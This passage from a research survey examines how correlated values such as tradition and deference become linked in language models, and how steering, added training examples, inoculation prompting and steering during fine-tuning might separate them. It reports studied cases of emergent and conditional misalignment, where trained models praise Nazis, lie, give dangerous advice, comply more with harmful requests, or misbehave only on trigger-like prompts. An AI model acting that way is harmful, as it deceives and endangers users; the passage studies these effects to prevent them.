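| What the component carries | Rise in tradition after resetting it | Rise in authority after resetting it |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed speaker, who influences both values | Smaller | Smaller |
| General machinery for verdicts | Smaller | Smaller |
| A step by which tradition affects authority | Unchanged | Smaller |
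| Deference that the vector picked up from its examples | Unchanged | Smaller |

Further interventions can distinguish these cases. If the component does general processing, removing it should also weaken the model's response to unrelated considerations, such as the cost of the rites. If it is a step from tradition to authority, a tradition vector made from different, balanced texts should activate it too. Without such tests, a component shared by two values is weak evidence for a shared cause, because values with different causes can depend on the same component.

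## Changing the training data so that the values come apart

Steering a model towards tradition while blocking the effect on authority takes extra computation every time the model runs. A developer could instead try to weaken the link between the two values during training, by changing the texts or how the model learns from them. This makes most sense if the model links the values because they covaried in its training data, but nobody seems to have tested that directly.

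### An experiment that would test it

The cross-effect between the two cultural axes in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* can't show whether covariance in training was the cause, because the training data never varied. A researcher could instead train three sets of small language models from scratch on synthetic texts. The sets would differ only in how often the two values appear together:

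| Correlation | Both values | Tradition only | Authority only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |

In every set, half of the texts are traditional and half are deferential. The researcher uses the same balanced texts to extract a tradition vector from each model, adjusts the vector's strength until tradition rises by two points, and measures the change in authority. If authority rises by 0.1 in the first set, 0.6 in the second and 1.4 in the third, covariance in the training data causes the cross-effect. If it rises by 0.6 in all three, the cross-effect has another cause.

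Fine-tuning an existing model would take less compute, but that model would already have learned to link tradition with authority. Invented preferences, such as for blue doors and odd numbers, would mostly avoid this problem.

No one appears to have published this experiment. Some researchers have varied correlations in small networks without steering them. Others have trained language models on one trait and measured the rest, but they didn't vary how the traits correlate in the data.

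### Correlated features in small networks

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress lists of the words in a passage and then rebuild them. Each word i has a direction wᵢ, and the network's output for it is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where f is 1 for a word that is present and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all the other words. If "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, overlapping directions help, because the presence of one word is evidence for the other.

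Whether the network uses this overlap depends on how many dimensions it has. With 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, networks with fewer than six dimensions reproduced the circle. A network with 12 dimensions gave each feature its own perpendicular direction, so the directions no longer reflected the correlations. With 10,000 words from Wikipedia, related words clustered at 200 dimensions and less so at 800, but the clusters came back when training penalised large weights.

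Prieto and colleagues did not steer these networks, but the effect of steering can be calculated from the formula. Adding wⱼ to the compressed activation changes the input to word i's ReLU by wᵢ·wⱼ, so the overlap is itself a cross-effect. Correlated data can therefore produce cross-effects, at least in a network with fewer dimensions than features. A language model probably has fewer dimensions than features too, but overlap predicts cross-effects less reliably there, as explained earlier.

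Chance also affects the layout. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* reports a 2025 comparison of ten networks per condition. The similarity of their layouts averaged about 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and between 0.80 and 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated. So the proposed experiment would need many seeds at a correlation of zero, because a single model might link two values by accident.

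It should also avoid sparse autoencoders trained on the correlated texts. In toy models, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that such autoencoders mix correlated features but not uncorrelated ones. The effect may be modest at low correlations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) varied the correlation scale from 0 to 0.25 and found that it mattered less than how tightly the features were packed.

### Training on one trait and measuring 24

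Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, built something close to a cross-effect matrix for training. They first removed test questions that also brought out other traits. They then pushed three models towards each of 24 traits, using instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations, or reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. Across 237 successful runs, an untargeted trait typically changed about a quarter as much as the target.

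Some of these changes would be hard to guess. Fine-tuning models to be cooperative made them 0.84 standard deviations more willing to comply with harmful requests and 0.62 standard deviations more punitive. Correlations between traits in people predicted the effects of fine-tuning only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.32), while the effects in other models predicted them much better (0.71). The link between two traits was also often lopsided. Under fine-tuning, the effect of training on trait A on trait B only weakly predicted the effect of training on B on trait A (0.18), though it predicted it better under reinforcement learning (0.56).

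Hunter and colleagues also found that some changes, which they call drift, occurred whatever the target was. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift moved the model back towards its base version. If authority rises after training on tradition, the developer should therefore check whether it rises as much after training on something unrelated.

### Emergent misalignment and its explanations

Emergent misalignment, mentioned earlier, is the best-known case of narrow training that changes many traits. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a model trained on insecure code praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Harmless training data can also cause misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports some misalignment in GPT-4.1 after it was trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder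 solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect.

The persona account described earlier attributes this to a shift in the assistant's character. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful training also suppressed features related to the assistant's identity. That fits a shift towards a villainous character, but also the rival idea in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that the model becomes worse at keeping characters distinct.

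*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the common cause to the dataset. Whoever selected the insecure code also fixed the apparent character of its writer, so every example shows both the task and a malicious persona. Training can't separate them, and the persona spreads to prompts that have nothing to do with code. This explanation is compatible with the persona account, but it suggests fixing the data. A collection of essays defending old wedding rites would have the same flaw if all the writers were deferential.

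Dubiński and colleagues add that the shift can depend on the prompt. Some of their models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions but many when the prompt resembled the training data, so a single change of character across all prompts can't fully explain the shift. Another difficulty is that Hunter and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.42 between the side effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, although both targeted the same traits. The two methods might bring out different characters who share the target trait, but then the persona account predicts little until someone identifies those characters.

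### Adding the missing combinations

The most direct remedy is to add texts that are traditional but not deferential, and texts that are deferential but not traditional. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tested a simple version of this on the training data of the open model Tülu 3, which tends to write "I hope it is correct" when it answers two-part maths problems. Models trained on data without the phrase never used it. Adding two-part problems without the phrase changed how often a model used it, so the model had learned the rate from the data.

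Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) did something similar with Schwartz's ten values in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They turned 594 value statements into 16,000 survey questions and recorded each model's usual ratings. To lower one value, they fine-tuned the model to give that value's statements the lowest rating and to keep its usual ratings for the other nine, including the neighbouring values.

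They then tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Verdicts moved in the expected direction for most of the seven values with enough posts, but for conformity they moved slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. Nie and colleagues suspect that statements about restraint or deference transfer less well than statements about action, which would make this method less useful for lowering deference. The test also gives half credit for a neutral verdict, so a model could improve its score just by becoming noncommittal, and it doesn't show whether the other nine values stayed the same.

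Adding good examples can fail if the model can tell them from the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when it was asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The data included many safe recipes but none for fish, so the model could tell the poisoned recipes from the safe ones by whether they were for fish.

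Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful chat had the same weakness. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 22.3% of the time when asked to answer as a Python string. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations afterwards didn't remove the problem either. Similarly, if all the traditional but non-deferential training texts are about folk music, a model might stay deferential about weddings.

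### Inoculation prompting

When the missing combinations are hard to write, a developer can change the prompts instead. In inoculation prompting, described earlier, the developer requests the unwanted trait during training and leaves the request out when people use the model. To teach a model tradition but not deference from deferential texts, the developer might use the instruction "You always defer to religious leaders and elders."

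Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When training included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The two traits always occurred together in the training answers, so the instruction must have caused the model to learn one more than the other.

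Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so the model has less to learn. Suppose the model chooses between a deferential and an independent reply, and the training text is deferential. Training raises the log-odds of the deferential reply in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the instruction raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, 1 − p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the increase in log-odds is one-ninth as large.

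In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews, using data with a planted correlation. Reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4, and the others always scored 0 to 2. The relationship was reversed in the test data. Adding an instruction to score reviews about ambience higher, only during training, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions about food or shoe size did much worse.

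In four of five cases, instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training also worked better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the model had not been trained to follow instructions, and none of the candidates brought out the behaviour. Wording also mattered, since replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the instruction much less effective at reducing flattery. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions to give harmful advice often failed to produce any, possibly because the model refused.

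Correlated values pose an extra problem, because an instruction to be deferential may also make the model more traditional. Traditional values in the training data would then also be less surprising, so the model would learn less of them. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, cite a case in which inoculating a model against playfulness also kept it from learning empathy.

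The unwanted trait can also return. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" could still make it misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts worded like the inoculation could trigger misalignment even when they meant the opposite. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts bring back more of the behaviour when they produce activations closer to those of the training prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced the instruction with a newly learned token, but negating the prompt still often triggered misalignment. A couple who write that they don't want to defer to their priest might therefore get a more deferential answer than a couple who never mention deference.

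Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduce both problems by using inoculation together with examples of the missing combination. Only 5% of their training examples showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They repeated these clean examples until they filled a quarter of the training run, paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, and inoculated the rest. In six tests, each with a model and a pair of traits such as French and capital letters, the unwanted trait leaked less than under ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted one. The unwanted trait leaked about as much as it did when 25 or 50% of the dataset was distinct clean examples, without repetition.

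The clean examples have to show the wanted trait. In the French test, examples with neither French nor capitals left the model speaking little more French than before training. Mislabelling a mixed example as clean increased leakage a good deal, but inoculating a clean example did little harm, so a developer who isn't sure whether a traditional text is deferential should inoculate it. These experiments involved two traits at a time and random labelling errors, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss subtle deference.

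### Steering during fine-tuning

A developer can also steer the model towards the unwanted trait during fine-tuning by adding a vector for that trait at one layer, then remove the vector after training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed this method in their 2025 paper on persona vectors. To teach a model tradition but not deference from deferential texts, the developer would add a deference vector.

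In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared this steering method with inoculation by training Qwen2.5-7B on replies that were both malicious and in capital letters. They set both methods to a strength that let the model learn about half of the capitalisation. The model scored 91.9 out of 100 for malice without protection, 37.5 with steering and 31.5 with inoculation. Stronger settings stopped nearly all the malice but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals, even though the two traits are unrelated.

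Inoculation and steering seem to work differently. Inoculation made the malicious replies less surprising, as Tan and colleagues proposed, but steering at this strength made them more surprising. The vector adds more malice than the text warrants, so training pushes the activations in the opposite direction. This opposing push explains only part of the protection, since steering still helped after Grant and colleagues removed that component of the training signal.

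This difference matters when a model already links two values. In a model that was already malicious, steering during further training on malicious data lowered the score by 61.0 points compared with unprotected training, while inoculation with several prompts lowered it by only 0.7. Inoculation with a single fixed prompt lowered it more, but still much less than steering did. Inoculation may therefore do little to separate tradition from deference if the model learned to associate them before fine-tuning.

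Steering during training can also affect traits other than the one it targets, and these effects can be asymmetric. A malice vector lowered a model's flattery score from 94.1 to 59.2, but a flattery vector lowered the malice score only from 91.7 to 81.4. A deference vector that contains some tradition would keep the model from learning part of the tradition that the developer wanted it to learn. The developer therefore still needs a vector for deference alone, with all the difficulties described earlier.

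The method sometimes barely changes even the trait it targets. On Qwen3-4B, it lowered a tendency to make things up only from 99.2 to 98.5, while inoculation lowered it to 56.3. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found that steering Llama-3.1-8B against the same tendency left the tendency at 94.6% but reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 61% to 22%. Scores for general knowledge and coherence hardly changed, so neither would have revealed the side effect. Fine-tuning on the made-up answers may have weakened the model's refusals, in which case the steering partly undid that damage. Each result comes from a single run.

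### Cost and permanence

| Procedure | What it needs | Where the change is | Adjustable for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing combinations | Texts labelled for both values | Weights | No |
| Inoculation | An instruction that brings out the unwanted value | Weights | No |
| Steering during fine-tuning | A vector for the unwanted value, and access to activations in training | Weights | No |
| Steering at run time | A vector for the wanted value, and access to activations whenever the model runs | Activations | Yes |

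Inoculation takes the least work of the training methods, because it adds only a line to each example. Writing and checking new texts takes the most, although Dymkiewicz and colleagues' results suggest that a small number may be enough. Steering at run time needs no retraining, and a developer who finds a bad cross-effect can switch the steering off at once.

Nie and colleagues are among the few who have compared training with run-time steering on values. Averaged over the seven values, fine-tuning moved verdicts by 5.1, 10.6 and 18.5 points in the three models, while steering moved them by at most 1.2. Steering has had much larger effects in other experiments, so the steering in this study may have been too weak for a fair comparison. The study also did not equalize the two methods' effects on the target value, which is necessary for comparing their effects on other values.

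A change to the weights lasts until someone trains the model again, but it may not take effect on every prompt, as the fishing-trip answers show. It also applies to everyone who uses that model, including people who want tradition and deference together. A developer could train a small set of add-on weights for each combination of values, as Nie and colleagues did for each value, but with many values and several strengths of each, run-time steering soon becomes more practical.
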